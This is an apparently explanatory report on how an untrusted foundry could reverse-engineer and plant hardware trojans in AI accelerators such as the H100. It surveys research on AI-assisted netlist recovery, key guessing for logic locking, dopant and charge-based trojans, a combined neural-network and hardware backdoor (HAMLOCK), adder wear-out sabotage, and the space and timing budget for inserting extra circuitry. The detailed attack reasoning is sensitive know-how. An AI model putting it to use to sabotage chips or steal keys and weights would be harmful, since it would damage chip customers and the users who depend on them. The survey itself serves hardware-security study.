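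Hobbyists had similar success in 2026 when they used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that such work suits AI agents because they can check the result automatically against the original. Circuits can be checked the same way, so a model can make many mistakes as long as it eventually produces something that passes. But the check covers only behaviour. It can confirm that an unnamed signal becomes 1 when a second is 1 and a third is 0, though no proof can confirm that the signal grants access to memory.

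### Comparison with one H100 compute block

An SM in the H100 has at most 556 million transistors, which would be about 139 million gates at four transistors per gate. The real gate count is lower because flip-flops use more transistors and part of each SM is memory.

| Recovered design | Gates | How many times larger an SM could be |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-interface controller (LOCA, final version) | 4,909 | 28,000 |
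| Part of an 80386 processor (LOCA, earlier version) | 20,794 | 6,700 |
| Sum of 13 products (RTLREX, no registers) | 91,584 | 1,500 |

None of these experiments comes close to a full understanding of an SM, let alone the whole chip. LOCA is also designed for circuits with a single clock, while a large accelerator has many. Its proofs for whole designs took up to 251 seconds on the test circuits, and Efe and colleagues say such proofs limit the size of design it can handle.

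The ratios overstate the difficulty in one respect, because LOCA's agents never see the whole netlist. The proof for a single cone normally treats the registers that feed the cone as free inputs, so it does not become harder as the rest of the chip grows. An attacker could also do without a proof for the whole SM. The 80386 run cost about $25, or 0.12 cents per gate. At that rate, 139 million gates would cost about $170,000, and at the rate for the small RISC-V processor they would cost about $500,000. These estimates assume that cost rises in proportion to size, though the repeated arithmetic units in each SM would reduce it. The attacker would get a very large collection of partly readable fragments and would still have to work out what they do together.

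A foundry that wants to understand only one part of the chip has much less circuitry to read. A controller with 20,000 gates, for example, is about the size of the largest LOCA recovery. It has around 80,000 transistors, one millionth of the H100's total, and would cover less than a thousandth of a square millimetre at the chip's average density. Reading such a block is already possible at least some of the time, but finding it may be harder.

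Several things would make the attacker's search easier. He could start from the chip's external connections, whose purpose is often clear from datasheets, and trace the wires inwards. He could ignore the SMs and the cache, which are easy to recognise because they repeat. If the foundry had supplied one of the neighbouring blocks, it would know what each of that block's pins does. A cooperating employee of the customer could also tell him where to look.

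### Blind insertion

Alexander Hepp and colleagues asked in 2022 how much an attacker could do with very little knowledge of the design. *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits* (2023), the doctoral thesis of Hepp's co-author Perez, reprints their study. In the earlier work by Perez and Pagliarini, the attacker had to spot the important wires by looking at the layout, which was possible for an encryption circuit with a familiar structure but would not work for an irregular or unknown design.

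Hepp's imagined attacker, like the employee in that work, starts with the layout, the process data and the cell library. The layout has no names, and nobody has told him what the circuit does. He has 24 hours to alter the layout. The software extracts the netlist and scores the signals, estimating how often each one changes, whether a register seems to belong to control or data, and which signals could carry information from a chosen input. It then picks places to connect a ready-made trojan.

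Hepp and colleagues tried 96 combinations of trigger, payload and target on layouts of four designs in a 65 nm process. The designs were three encryption or hashing circuits and PULPino, a small RISC-V microcontroller. Most of the resulting layouts they reported in detail could be manufactured, although some trojans did not fit in the available space. On the two designs for which they gave times, the attack took between 24 and 50 minutes, most of it spent extracting the netlist and analysing power and timing. They concluded that an attacker does not need to understand the design fully. They stopped at finished layouts and did not make any of the 96 variants in silicon.

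The trojans in the experiment did rather crude harm. Some wasted power, and others flipped bits or forced them to fixed values. Altering bits could be damaging in the encryption and hashing circuits, where almost every data bit matters. One trojan for PULPino was meant to slow the processor down by repeatedly making it discard unfinished instructions. Choosing that effect required understanding part of the circuit, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had learned, from an insider for example, which registers control the processor core.

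It may be possible to choose where to make a change even in a large netlist. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, automated the search for rarely active regions in industrial-scale netlists, which they describe as having up to millions of wires. The detection programs they tested, which use machine learning on graphs, failed to find the circuits they added. But they wanted test cases for detectors, so their additions leave the design's function unchanged. The work shows that software can find rarely active regions in a large design, but not whether a change there would do harm useful to an attacker.

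On an accelerator, a randomly chosen point would often be a poor place to tamper. Much of the chip is arithmetic circuitry repeated thousands of times, and a fault in one copy might produce a few wrong numbers that a neural network tolerates. The fault could also look like an ordinary defect, and the customer might switch off the affected SM. An attacker who wants to sabotage the product in any way possible could accept those odds, but one who wants to defeat a particular protection could not.

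### Behaviour that depends on firmware

Even a perfect netlist can leave out much of what determines a chip's behaviour, because the layout does not include the firmware, apart from any start-up code fixed in read-only memory. For example, the signal *locked* might come from a register that firmware sets once, a few milliseconds after power-on. The netlist would show that something can set the register, but not when that happens or whether another mechanism protects the same memory, so an attacker could succeed in disabling the guard and still gain nothing.

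This is a serious problem for blind insertion. To estimate how often signals change, Hepp and colleagues assume that each flip-flop holds a 1 half the time. They call this reasonable for encryption circuits and approximately correct for other large ones. The assumption is wrong for a configuration bit that firmware sets at start-up and never changes again. A trigger that depends on several such bits might be estimated as extremely rare, yet fire constantly in use or never. Their method uses a formal tool to check that some sequence of inputs can activate the trigger, but the tool doesn't account for which sequences the firmware allows.

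The objection is weaker for rare states. The netlist contains the rules for every state, however rare, and a formal proof covers them all. Efe and colleagues chose proofs over simulation partly for this reason. However, the netlist does not show which states the chip enters in practice.

An attacker can get some of that information elsewhere. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver, which refers to many of the chip's control registers, and anyone can buy the previous generation and observe it in use. Karadağ and colleagues describe one study in which analysts simulated a recovered circuit with real-world inputs and traced the circuit's behavior. But at tape-out, the new chip and its final firmware may not exist yet. The foundry would learn more by waiting for a revised version of the chip, because the first version would be on sale by then.

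A trojan that is always active, or that responds to a pattern in the data passing through a bus, depends much less on the firmware than one that has to act at a particular step of start-up.

### Logic locking

The customer could also try to make the circuit unreadable with logic locking. In the memory guard, an XOR gate could sit between the NOR gate and the flip-flop, with one bit of a secret key as its other input. The guard works normally if the bit is 0, but if it is 1, the XOR gate inverts the signal and the guard grants access exactly when it should refuse. The customer would load the key after manufacture, so the foundry would see the XOR gate but not the key. With 16 such bits, there are 65,536 possible keys.

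Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published the best-known attack on locking in 2015. Software searches for an input on which some of the possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker applies that input to a working chip, discards every key whose output would differ from the chip's, and repeats this until all the remaining keys give the same output for every input. For the single key bit in the memory guard, one test is enough. Locking therefore offers little protection once a chip is on sale, because the attacker can buy a working one to test.

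Before the first chips are made, the attacker has no working chip to query. Efe and colleagues tested this case by adding 8-bit and 16-bit keys to three small designs. In all eight runs, LOCA produced RTL provably equivalent to the locked circuit, but the RTL still depended on the unknown key, so the original design was not recovered. They then asked the models to guess the keys. GPT-6.1-sol was right in 69 of 120 replies and found each of the six keys at least once, while the Claude models were right in six of 150. Random guesses at a 16-bit key would almost never succeed, so the structure of a locked circuit evidently reveals something about the key.

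A guess is of limited use if the attacker cannot confirm it. Agreement between guesses does not prove them right, since Haiku gave the same wrong key for one design ten times in a row. But an attacker may not need the whole key. In the memory guard he would have two possible readings, and the one in which the guard admits only forbidden requests makes little sense. He might also avoid the locked parts or resort to blind insertion. Hepp and colleagues left open how far locking would hinder their method.

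Another form of locking adds a state machine that holds the design in reset until it receives the right sequence of inputs. HARPOON is a well-known example. The weakness is that the sequence is built into the circuit, which the foundry has. Wallat and colleagues used HAL to read the sequence from the recovered state machine, then altered the netlist to skip the lock. In 2026, Haiku, given only the netlist, found the correct sequence in 52 of 60 replies.

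Customers can also rearrange a circuit without changing its function, for example by encoding its states differently or duplicating flip-flops. LOCA still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs on circuits that Efe and colleagues had disguised this way. In three of the four failures, a safeguard stopped the run because the model had used a forbidden name.

Locking uses ordinary gates, so a 3–5 nm process doesn't rule it out. The extra gates take up space and timing slack, and the customer has to store a key securely in every chip and deliver it without the foundry's help. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with a hardened layout, so the protection depends less on the secrecy of the key. For an accelerator, locking a few security blocks would be more realistic than locking the whole chip, but an attacker might then use the key gates to locate the important circuits.

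### Split manufacturing

Split manufacturing hides part of the wiring from the foundry. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lower metal layers, and a second foundry that the customer trusts adds the upper ones. The first foundry can still identify every cell but cannot see all the connections. In the memory guard, the short wires between the inverter, the NOR gate and the flip-flop would probably be in the lower layers. If the *locked* signal comes from the far side of a block, its wire may run through an upper layer, and the first foundry would see only two unconnected ends.

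Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013) that an attacker can often guess the missing wires. Placement software puts connected cells close together to keep wires short, so the nearest suitable loose end is a likely match. Their attack correctly restored 96% of the missing connections on academic test circuits. Designers can respond by moving cells apart or routing more wires through the hidden layers, but this makes the chip somewhat slower and larger.

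Perez surveyed the later attacks and defences and found no agreement on how secure the technique is. Some researchers consider a simple split sufficient and others do not, and they use such different circuits and measures that their results often cannot be compared. Perez also called for more demonstrations in silicon and judged the technique impractical for large-scale production.

Split manufacturing has severe practical problems at 3–5 nm. Only a leading-edge factory can make the fine wires in the lowest metal layers, so a customer that hides these layers needs a trusted foundry about as advanced as the untrusted one. If the customer hides only the coarse upper layers, an older factory might be able to make them, but the untrusted foundry still sees most of the local wiring and can read small blocks almost as before. In both cases, unfinished wafers have to travel between companies, and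 the second factory must align its layers with the first's. When chips fail, each company can blame the other. A customer that already depends on TSMC for its most advanced layers could therefore use split manufacturing to hide some long connections, but not the contents of a block like the memory guard.

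## Kinds of malicious change and what each could do to an accelerator

Once an attacker has found the memory guard in the recovered netlist, how he changes it determines how many masks he must alter and whether he can switch the effect on and off.

### Ways to change a circuit

An additive change puts new cells and wires into the layout, such as a gate that holds *grant* at 1 and the cells that trigger it. The attacker can choose almost any effect and can keep the trojan dormant until they want to use it.

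Substitution swaps an existing cell for another. If the attacker replaces the guard's NOR gate with a cell that inverts the other input regardless of *locked*, the guard grants every request. The change is always active, so a test that requests access to locked memory would expose it. A swap can have a crude trigger if the two cells' outputs differ only for a rare combination of inputs. For example, a NOR gate and an XNOR gate give different outputs only when both inputs are 1.

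A subtractive change removes cells or wires. The attacker could cut the *locked* wire just before the NOR gate and tie that gate input to ground, so that the guard always treats the memory as unlocked. In 2019, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* described both substitution and subtraction as largely unexplored, and reported no known example that was both stealthy and under the attacker's control. Dorschel and colleagues have since studied swaps between cells that look alike under a microscope.

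The attacker can also change the doping, the impurities that make a patch of silicon n-type or p-type, while leaving every cell and wire in place. Other process changes, such as a different dose of impurities across the whole wafer, need no new mask. An analogue trojan is an additive change whose trigger uses stored electric charge instead of digital logic.

Foundries do not publish which masks each cell uses, so the mask counts below are rough estimates based on the layers each change would affect at 3–5 nm.

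| Change | What the attacker must understand | Masks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add digital cells | One block, and a signal to trigger on | Tens | Almost anything, on command |
| Add an analogue trigger | One block, and how often its wires switch | Tens | Force a chosen bit, on command |
| Swap a cell | One block | About ten or more | Change one function, usually for good |
| Cut or reroute wires | One block, or just the arithmetic | One to ten | Disable a check, or cause uneven wear |
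| Change the doping of chosen transistors | One block | One or two | Fix a bit, or leak data through power use |
| Change a process setting | Nothing about the design | None | Wear out the whole chip early |

### The doping-level trojan

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described how to hold a cell's output constant without changing its wiring. An inverter has a p-type transistor that can connect its output to the power supply and an n-type transistor that can connect it to ground. The researchers gave the p-type transistor the wrong dopant, which made it a permanent connection to the supply, and used the same method to disconnect the n-type transistor from ground. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input. Doping only part of a transistor's area weakens it instead.

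They applied this to a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator holds two secret 128-bit values, *K* and *c*, which change constantly. It uses the AES cipher to encrypt *c* with *K* as the key, and the result is the random number:

r = AES_K(c)

Becker and colleagues altered the flip-flops that store these values, changing four of the 32 transistors in each. All of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* then stay fixed at values the attacker has chosen, so he needs to try only 2ⁿ possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸. They tested *n* = 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try. The numbers still look random to anyone else, because AES produces very different outputs from similar inputs, and they passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the US standards institute.

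The generator also tests itself at every start by running on a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. The attacker can pass this test by searching for fixed values that give the right checksum, which takes a few billion simulated tries. The attack worked partly because Intel had kept scan chains out of the generator for security reasons and relied on the self-test. With a scan chain, a tester would normally find a stuck flip-flop very quickly.

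Becker and colleagues also altered two gates in a version of AES designed to hide its power use. The outputs stayed correct, but the gates drew extra current for certain data. In simulation, someone who knew the pattern could recover the key from power measurements, while the usual power-analysis attacks worked no better than before. The trojan that Perez and Pagliarini had made in 65 nm silicon also leaks a key through power use, but it uses added cells.

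Becker and colleagues simulated both doping-level trojans with a 45 nm cell library but built neither. Transistors in a 3–5 nm process have a different shape, and foundries grow much of their doped material as crystal, in separate steps for n-type and p-type. An attacker would have to alter the masks for those steps, and the 45 nm simulations do not show whether the altered cells would behave as intended.

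*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) soon refuted the claim that a microscope could not find the change. Sugawara and colleagues imaged a test chip that used the same principle to hide its circuits. At the level of the contacts, where the wiring meets the silicon, they could tell the dopant types apart by their brightness. To see this, the customer would have to remove more layers than usual, which one estimate puts at 16 times the cost of stopping at the metal wiring.

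A more basic limitation is that a doping change can only alter existing circuits, which makes it hard to build a good trigger. A change without a trigger is always on, so it suits functions whose correct output is hard to check. For example, nobody can tell by inspection whether a single random number is the right one, but a memory guard that allows every access is easy to catch.

### A trigger made of stored charge

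Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, designed a trojan with an elaborate trigger that takes up about as much space as one or two ordinary cells. A digital trigger that waits for many rare events needs flip-flops to count them. A2 counts with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Each time a chosen wire switches on, a small capacitor that has been charged to the supply voltage shares its charge with a larger one. If the larger capacitor is at voltage *V*, the voltage rises by

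ΔV = C_small × (V_supply − V) ÷ (C_small + C_large)

If the small capacitor accounts for a tenth of the total capacitance and no charge leaks away, the larger capacitor starts from zero and passes half the supply voltage on the seventh switch. In reality charge leaks, so occasional switching has no effect and the trigger resets itself within microseconds. But if the wire switches fast enough for long enough, the voltage passes a threshold, and an extra gate on the reset line of a chosen flip-flop forces the flip-flop to a new value.

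Yang and colleagues put A2 into the OR1200, a small open-source processor, and had the chip made in a 65 nm process. The chosen flip-flop held the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system. The chosen wire rarely switches in normal use, but a program written for the purpose can make it switch rapidly. They tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C, and the attack program gained the operating system's privileges in every case. Five benchmark programs never triggered the trojan. A version that required two wires to switch in turn also worked. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, while a digital trojan designed to do the same job needed 91 cells and 382 square micrometres.

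These chips are the best evidence for the third premise because they show a complete and serious attack in real silicon. However, Yang and colleagues chose and laid out the processor themselves, so they knew what every signal was for. They accept that a foundry would find it harder to work this out. They also showed they could find the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names, by running test programs that made it change at particular clock ticks. That is easier for a processor with a public instruction set than for an accelerator that nobody outside the company has used.

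They also expect attackers to have trouble with processors that contain several copies of the same unit, since the attacker's program may run on a copy without the trojan. If the H100's layout file describes the SM only once, a single edit would put the trojan in every copy. An insider working on flattened data, which describes each copy separately, would have to repeat the edit or hope that the program runs on an altered copy.

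Researchers have proposed defences against A2 specifically. *T-TER* surrounds important wires with guard wires, so that an attacker cannot reach the important wires without measurably disturbing the guards. Its overhead is about 1%. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) uses monitors instead. According to *TAAL* (2019), a paper on attacking logic locking, these measure how often likely victim wires switch and raise an alarm when the rate passes a threshold.

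Both defences require the customer to guess which wires an attacker would choose. The monitors are also part of the layout the foundry receives, and Becker and colleagues point out that an attacker can tamper with detection circuits.

### Harm to a data-centre accelerator

An accelerator in a data centre holds model weights, users' data and the keys that protect them. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the host computer and sign a statement about the firmware it is running (attestation). Its operator can divide it among as many as seven users. These functions all depend on small control circuits like the memory guard. An attacker who changed the right bit might let one user read another's memory, or make the chip sign a false statement about its firmware. A weakened random-number generator could make the chip's encryption keys guessable.

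These targets are plausible but extrapolated from experiments on small processors and encryption circuits. Two recent studies deal with AI hardware directly, and both involve tampering with the arithmetic.

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split an attack between a neural network and the chip that runs it. They slightly altered the weights of an image classifier so that one to three of its neurons produced unusually high values when a small square pattern appeared in the image. On its own, the classifier still gave the right answer. A trojan in the hardware monitored those neurons, checking only the sign of the value or its exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its size). When the high values appeared, the trojan added a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

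The tests used three fairly small networks: LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The attack succeeded on 100% of images containing the pattern when one neuron was altered, and on 93–100% when three were. The altered networks lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on normal images. Without the trojan, the networks put at most 0.6% of images with the pattern in the attacker's class, so tools that checked only the network for a backdoor found nothing.

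The trojan took up 71 to 100 square micrometres in a 45 nm design. Even at 100 square micrometres, it would occupy about one part in eight million of an H100. Amgain and colleagues estimated the trojan's area with design software and made no chips. They did not run hardware tests, which they considered impractical against such a small trojan.

Their study did not cover commercial GPUs, and the attack would be hard to transfer to one. The attacker must get altered weights into the victim's model. He might do this by publishing a model for others to download, but that would not affect a company that trains its own models. He also needs the altered neurons to run on the circuits that contain the trojan. In a chip built for one fixed network, the design guarantees this. For general-purpose accelerators, Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the vendor's software and can steer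 the work to those circuits. TSMC does not control NVIDIA's software, so a foundry would need an accomplice or a differently designed attack.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that makes the multipliers wear out early, without altering the model or adding cells. A p-type transistor is switched on when its input is 0, and it gradually becomes slower the more time it spends on. A full adder, the basic part of a multiplier, adds three bits. The order of the bits doesn't change the sum, but it does affect which transistors spend the most time on. An attacker can therefore connect an input that is usually 0 to the pin where the wear will do the most harm.

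An adder's three inputs can be ordered in only six ways, so the software tries all six for each adder along the slowest paths and keeps the worst. In simulations of a 22 nm process, rewiring every adder on the slowest path of an 8-bit multiplier added 29% to its delay after four years, beyond normal ageing. The added delay was 48% in another common type of multiplier.

Chip designers leave a timing margin for ageing, and Heidary and Joardar set theirs to cover the worst delay expected from four years of normal wear. When every adder was rewired, 16% of all possible inputs to the 8-bit multiplier caused delays beyond that margin after four years, compared with 7% and 2% for two earlier wear-out attacks. When only the slowest path was rewired, the figure was 3%, so an attacker who wants many errors has to make many changes.

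They then fed the errors into small AI models. Accuracy held steady at first and fell once the delay exceeded the margin. The largest loss after four years was 64%. Darknet, an image classifier, lost 55 percentage points, while the language model BERT lost about 15 on a task with two possible answers. They expect greater losses on harder language tasks. Nobody has made a chip with this change, and a real accelerator may have a larger margin than the simulated one. A customer that noticed the errors could get correct results again by slowing the clock, probably by about a fifth.

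This attack requires very little understanding of the chip, because multipliers are easy to recognise in a netlist. The attacker needs a rough idea of which input bits are usually 0, but he does not have to find a particular control signal or know what the firmware does.

A foundry could also shorten a chip's life by changing the doping across the whole wafer, an idea that dates from 2010. This requires no knowledge of the design, but Becker and colleagues note that it is hard to predict when such chips will fail. Some might fail during the customer's reliability trials.

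Shutdown is the simplest payload, since a single gate on a central reset or clock signal could stop the chip. Timing the shutdown is harder. Amgain and colleagues suggest a counter that waits for a set period or number of calculations. At 1.5 billion ticks a second, a 56-bit counter could measure a year, and its flip-flops would need only about 1,300 transistors. But an ordinary counter loses its count whenever the chip loses power, so the delay would depend on how the operator runs the machine. A delay based on wear would avoid this problem, because the damage remains when the power is off.

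### Working and usable trojans

A2 worked in all ten chips, but only if the attacker could run a program on them. Whether an attacker can do that on an accelerator depends on who operates it. In a public cloud, an attacker can rent time on the chip and run almost any code. Yang and colleagues explicitly consider an attacker inside a virtual machine, which is how cloud customers usually work. If the trojan removed the barrier between users, the attacker could read the memory of other users of the same chip.

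An AI company's private cluster is much harder to reach. Outsiders can send prompts, but the company's software turns them into numbers, combines them with other people's requests and divides the work among many chips, so the attacker does not choose the instructions or the unit that executes them. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier processor trojan, added at the design stage, that gave an attacker full control when a particular network packet arrived. But a host computer usually unpacks such packets before an accelerator receives their data.

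The attacker could instead make the trojan respond to a pattern in the data, but short patterns occur by chance. A trigger that watches one arithmetic unit for a single 32-bit value would fire about once every three seconds if the unit produced 1.5 billion results a second and every value were equally likely. A longer pattern avoids this, but the attacker then has to ensure that the pattern passes through the customer's software unchanged.

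Theft also requires a way to get the data out. The accelerator passes its results to the host or to other accelerators, and the customer's software controls what leaves the data centre. A trojan could instead leak data through the chip's power use, but someone would have to measure it, either near the machine or through the data centre's monitoring.

A trojan that leaks data slowly is a more practical way to steal keys than model weights. At an assumed 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second to leak, while a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years. Hiding a megabyte a second in ordinary network traffic would cut the time for the model to about twelve days, but the attacker would need to control some of the customer's software or network equipment. An attacker with that much access might be able to steal the weights without a trojan.

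The exception is a system in which the chip has to protect data from its own operator. A company might rent accelerators from a cloud provider it does not fully trust and rely on encryption and attestation to keep its weights secret. A dishonest provider can run programs on the host, measure power use and watch the network, so it already has ways to send signals to a trojan and collect what it leaks. A trojan that leaked a key or faked the attestation could be very useful to an attacker working with that provider.

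The weakened random-number generator needs no trigger either, and the chip sends nothing unusual. The attacker only has to intercept encrypted traffic and know how the customer turns the random numbers into keys. If the software mixes in random numbers from another source, as careful systems do, the attacker may gain nothing from the trojan.

Sabotage is easier because the attacker doesn't have to get any data out. To spoil results or stop the chip at a chosen moment, he still has to reach it, but the adder attack needs no contact with the chip after manufacture. However, it affects every buyer's chips, because they are all made from the same masks, and the buyers could include companies in the attacker's own country. He could add a trigger to spare them, but he would then have to get a signal to the chips he wanted to damage.

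## Room, wiring and timing in a finished layout

Suppose an attacker has found the memory guard and wants to add a payload gate and a small trigger. The customer considers the layout finished, so the new cells have to fit around the existing cells and wires. They need empty space on the silicon, free routes for their wires, and enough timing slack for the chip to keep working at full speed.

### Gaps, fillers and late repairs

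Standard cells sit in rows of narrow slots called placement sites. *ICAS* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues), a study of how easily a foundry could add circuits to a layout, reports that cells typically occupy only 60–70% of the sites. The remaining space makes room for wiring. Every cell's pins must connect to the metal above, and the routing software cannot reach them all if the cells are too close together.

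Before tape-out, designers put filler cells and spare cells in these gaps. Filler cells do no computing. Some join the doped regions that neighbouring cells share, and others are capacitors that steady the supply voltage. Spare cells are working gates that are not yet part of the circuit. If engineers find a bug after the masks are made, they can wire in a spare gate by remaking only some of the metal-layer masks.

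Engineers usually make such a repair with an ECO. They give the layout software an amended netlist, and it places any new cells, draws their wires, and leaves almost everything else where it was. An ECO after mask-making normally has to use the spare cells, but an earlier one can use any gap. An attacker who has the layout before mask-making can therefore replace fillers with his own cells. The circuit would still compute the same results, although the supply voltage could become less steady if he removed many capacitors from one spot.

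### Why an added wire slows its neighbours

To change a signal from 0 to 1, a gate has to charge the wire at its output and every input connected to that wire. If the attacker attaches another wire and another input, the gate has more to charge and the signal arrives later. A new wire can also delay the signal on an existing wire by running beside it without touching it, because two parallel wires act as a capacitor.

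The extra delay from a new connection is roughly

delay ≈ 0.7 × R × C

where *R* is the electrical resistance of the gate driving the wire and *C* is the added capacitance. The values for a real accelerator are secret, so the following example uses assumed ones of a plausible size.

At 1.5 billion ticks a second, each clock period lasts 667 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second). Suppose the *locked* signal takes 645 ps, including the designers' safety margin, to leave its register, cross the block, pass through the NOR gate and settle at the flip-flop. That leaves 22 ps of slack.

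The attacker attaches a new gate input to the *locked* wire so that the trigger can read its signal. If the input and 5 micrometres of connecting wire add 1.5 femtofarads, and the driving gate has a resistance of 5,000 ohms, the signal slows down by about 5 picoseconds. With 50 micrometres of connecting wire, the added capacitance would be about 10.5 femtofarads and the delay about 37 picoseconds, which exceeds the path's timing margin. He therefore has to find room for at least part of the trigger close to the *locked* wire.

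The payload adds more delay than the trigger because it sits in the path itself. A gate that can force *grant* to 1, placed between the NOR gate and the flip-flop, might add 18 ps. With the 5 ps from the trigger, the path would be 23 ps slower and miss its deadline by 1 ps.

Such a small miss would not ruin the chip. Designers calculate timing for slow chips in bad conditions, so most chips would still work at full speed, though a few might fail. *TroLLoc* points out that a foundry could blame a slight loss of speed on normal manufacturing variation. The attacker could also avoid the problem by tapping a wire with more slack or by replacing a gate on the path with a faster version.

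Slack may be scarce, though, because designers use it to save power. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout process in which the software checks for slack after routing and, if there is any, makes the design more power-efficient. An accelerator's designers have a reason to do the same, since power limits how fast the chip can run.

### Measuring how open a layout is

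Trippel and colleagues built ICAS, software that takes three measurements from a finished layout, so that designers could count an attacker's opportunities before tape-out.

Trigger space is the size of each connected group of open sites, counting fillers as open. According to Trippel and colleagues, the analogue A2 trojan described earlier needs 20 sites, while its digital counterpart needs 1,444. A trojan that leaks an encryption key needs 2,553. An attacker can split a large trojan among several gaps, but the wires between its parts then become longer.

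Net blockage is the extent to which other wires surround a sensitive one and leave no place to attach to it. ICAS combines the blocked share of the wire's edges on its own metal layer with the blocked share of the area directly above and below:

blockage = ⅔ × (same layer) + ⅓ × (layers above and below)

If neighbouring wires blocked 90% of the edges of *locked* and 60% of the area above and below it, the overall blockage would be 80%, and the attacker would still have places to connect.

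Route distance is how far a large enough gap lies from an open point on the sensitive wire, compared with the lengths of ordinary wires in the same design. For a trojan that must keep up with the chip's clock, Trippel and colleagues accept a distance up to three standard deviations from the average wire length. They treat this as a rough substitute for a full timing calculation.

Researchers made 60 layouts of the small OR1200 processor in a 45 nm process, with target densities of 50%, 70% and 90% and clock speeds from 100 MHz to 1 GHz. Packing the cells more tightly left fewer large gaps, but some remained even in the best layouts. At 90% density, meeting the design's own timing requirements can also become almost impossible. The researchers then tested a defence that fills the gaps nearest the sensitive wires with cells whose removal the customer could detect. This reduced the number of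 possible insertions on the OR1200 and two other designs but did not eliminate them.

ICAS assumes that the attacker knows which wires are sensitive, and it ignores some practical problems, such as a trojan that draws too much current for its part of the chip. But it underestimates the attacker by counting only existing gaps. Trippel and colleagues thought that moving the customer's cells to create new gaps would be extremely difficult, since every move could break a timing limit or a design rule and force further moves. Later experiments showed that commercial ECO software can do much of this work.

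### The 65 nm silicon demonstration

Perez and Pagliarini used an ECO to add trojans to four encryption cores on one chip. Two ran the AES cipher, at 100 MHz and 1 GHz. The other two ran PRESENT, a cipher for small devices, at 95 and 950 MHz. The researchers chose dense layouts to make the insertion harder.

The trojan contains a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1, which uses power. Two bits of the secret key set the loop's length and therefore its speed, so the oscillator draws one of four levels of current. It starts when the core finishes an encryption, so the core's own power use does not mask the oscillator's. The trojan then steps through the key two bits at a time.

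The trojan took up very different amounts of room in the two ciphers. *Side-Channel Trojan Insertion* (Perez, Imran and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same method, gives the share of occupied space in each core before and after the ECO.

| Core | Clock speed | Density before | Density after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, slow | 100 MHz | 75% | 78.2% |
| AES, fast | 1 GHz | 72% | 73.0% |
| PRESENT, slow | 95 MHz | 70% | 82.1% |
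| PRESENT, fast | 950 MHz | 69% | 80.3% |

The ECO software placed and connected the trojan in all eight layouts, which included a less dense version of each core. It removed only fillers and left the customer's cells where they were. In the fast PRESENT core, the total length of signal wire grew by about 43%. Roughly two-thirds of the new wire went into the upper layers, which were less crowded and matter less for the core's speed.

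Perez and Pagliarini had designed the cores with a safety margin of 20 ps on every path, which they describe as similar to industry practice. At 950 MHz, that is about 2% of the clock period. The trojan used part of the margin in the fast PRESENT core, but the core still met its speed target. Parts of the trojan could not run as fast as the two fast cores, so the researchers gave it a slower clock, at one-eighth of the core's speed for AES and one-sixteenth for PRESENT.

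The researchers tested 25 finished chips, and all of them worked normally. For the attack, they loaded a key whose first eight bits included all four two-bit combinations, ran one encryption and measured the current. They did this three times for each core on each chip. On any given chip, they could tell the four current levels apart in every core.

The trojan fit poorly in the fast AES core. No single area had enough empty space for the oscillator, so the software spread its cells out, which made the wires between them longer. The oscillator ran more slowly than planned, and the steps in current were about 60 microamps instead of roughly 200. The levels also varied more from chip to chip. The trojan still worked, but one with a smaller margin for error might have failed.

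The whole attack took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computer time:

- 17 minutes to extract the netlist
- 48 minutes to estimate the clock speed and power use
- 6 minutes to insert all four trojans

Laying out the design again with the trojans included would have taken more than six hours.

These times don't include the search for the sensitive circuit. Perez and Pagliarini assumed that the attacker could recognise an encryption core and the register holding its key, though they say PRESENT would be harder to find than AES. They had designed all four cores themselves, so the experiment shows how quickly someone can alter a known target. Finding the target in an accelerator with secret RTL would probably take much longer than 71 minutes.

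The time needed to insert a trojan should not grow much with chip size, because an engineering change order (ECO) changes only a small area. Extraction takes longer on a larger chip, and Perez and Pagliarini warn that timing and power analysis could become overwhelming. The attacker could use quicker, less accurate settings, at some risk to the trojan. He could also cut out part of the layout, work on it, and merge it back. Perez and Pagliarini did not try this, and they say that a mistake in the merge could damage the original design.

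### The 7 nm contest

The four cores had no special protection. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, reports the results of a 2023 public contest in which designers tried to keep trojans out. Fourteen teams signed up and four reached the final. The 23 designers on those four teams spent an estimated 3,240 hours on their defences, and the three experts who played the attackers spent about 1,080 hours.

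The organisers supplied layouts of six encryption and hashing cores, ranging from about 10,000 to 264,000 cells. The defenders could rearrange a layout in any way that preserved its function, met its timing and broke no design rules. Their score depended equally on security and design quality, so they could not simply make the chip slow or power-hungry. Most teams shrank the layouts to reduce empty space. They also added cells, or moved existing ones to break up large gaps. For four of the six cores, the densest layouts had more than 91% of their sites occupied.

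The attackers wrote 36 trojans, six for each core. Some leaked secret data, some corrupted a core's results, and others wasted power. Each trojan had 25 to 46 cells, less than half a percent of the number in its core.

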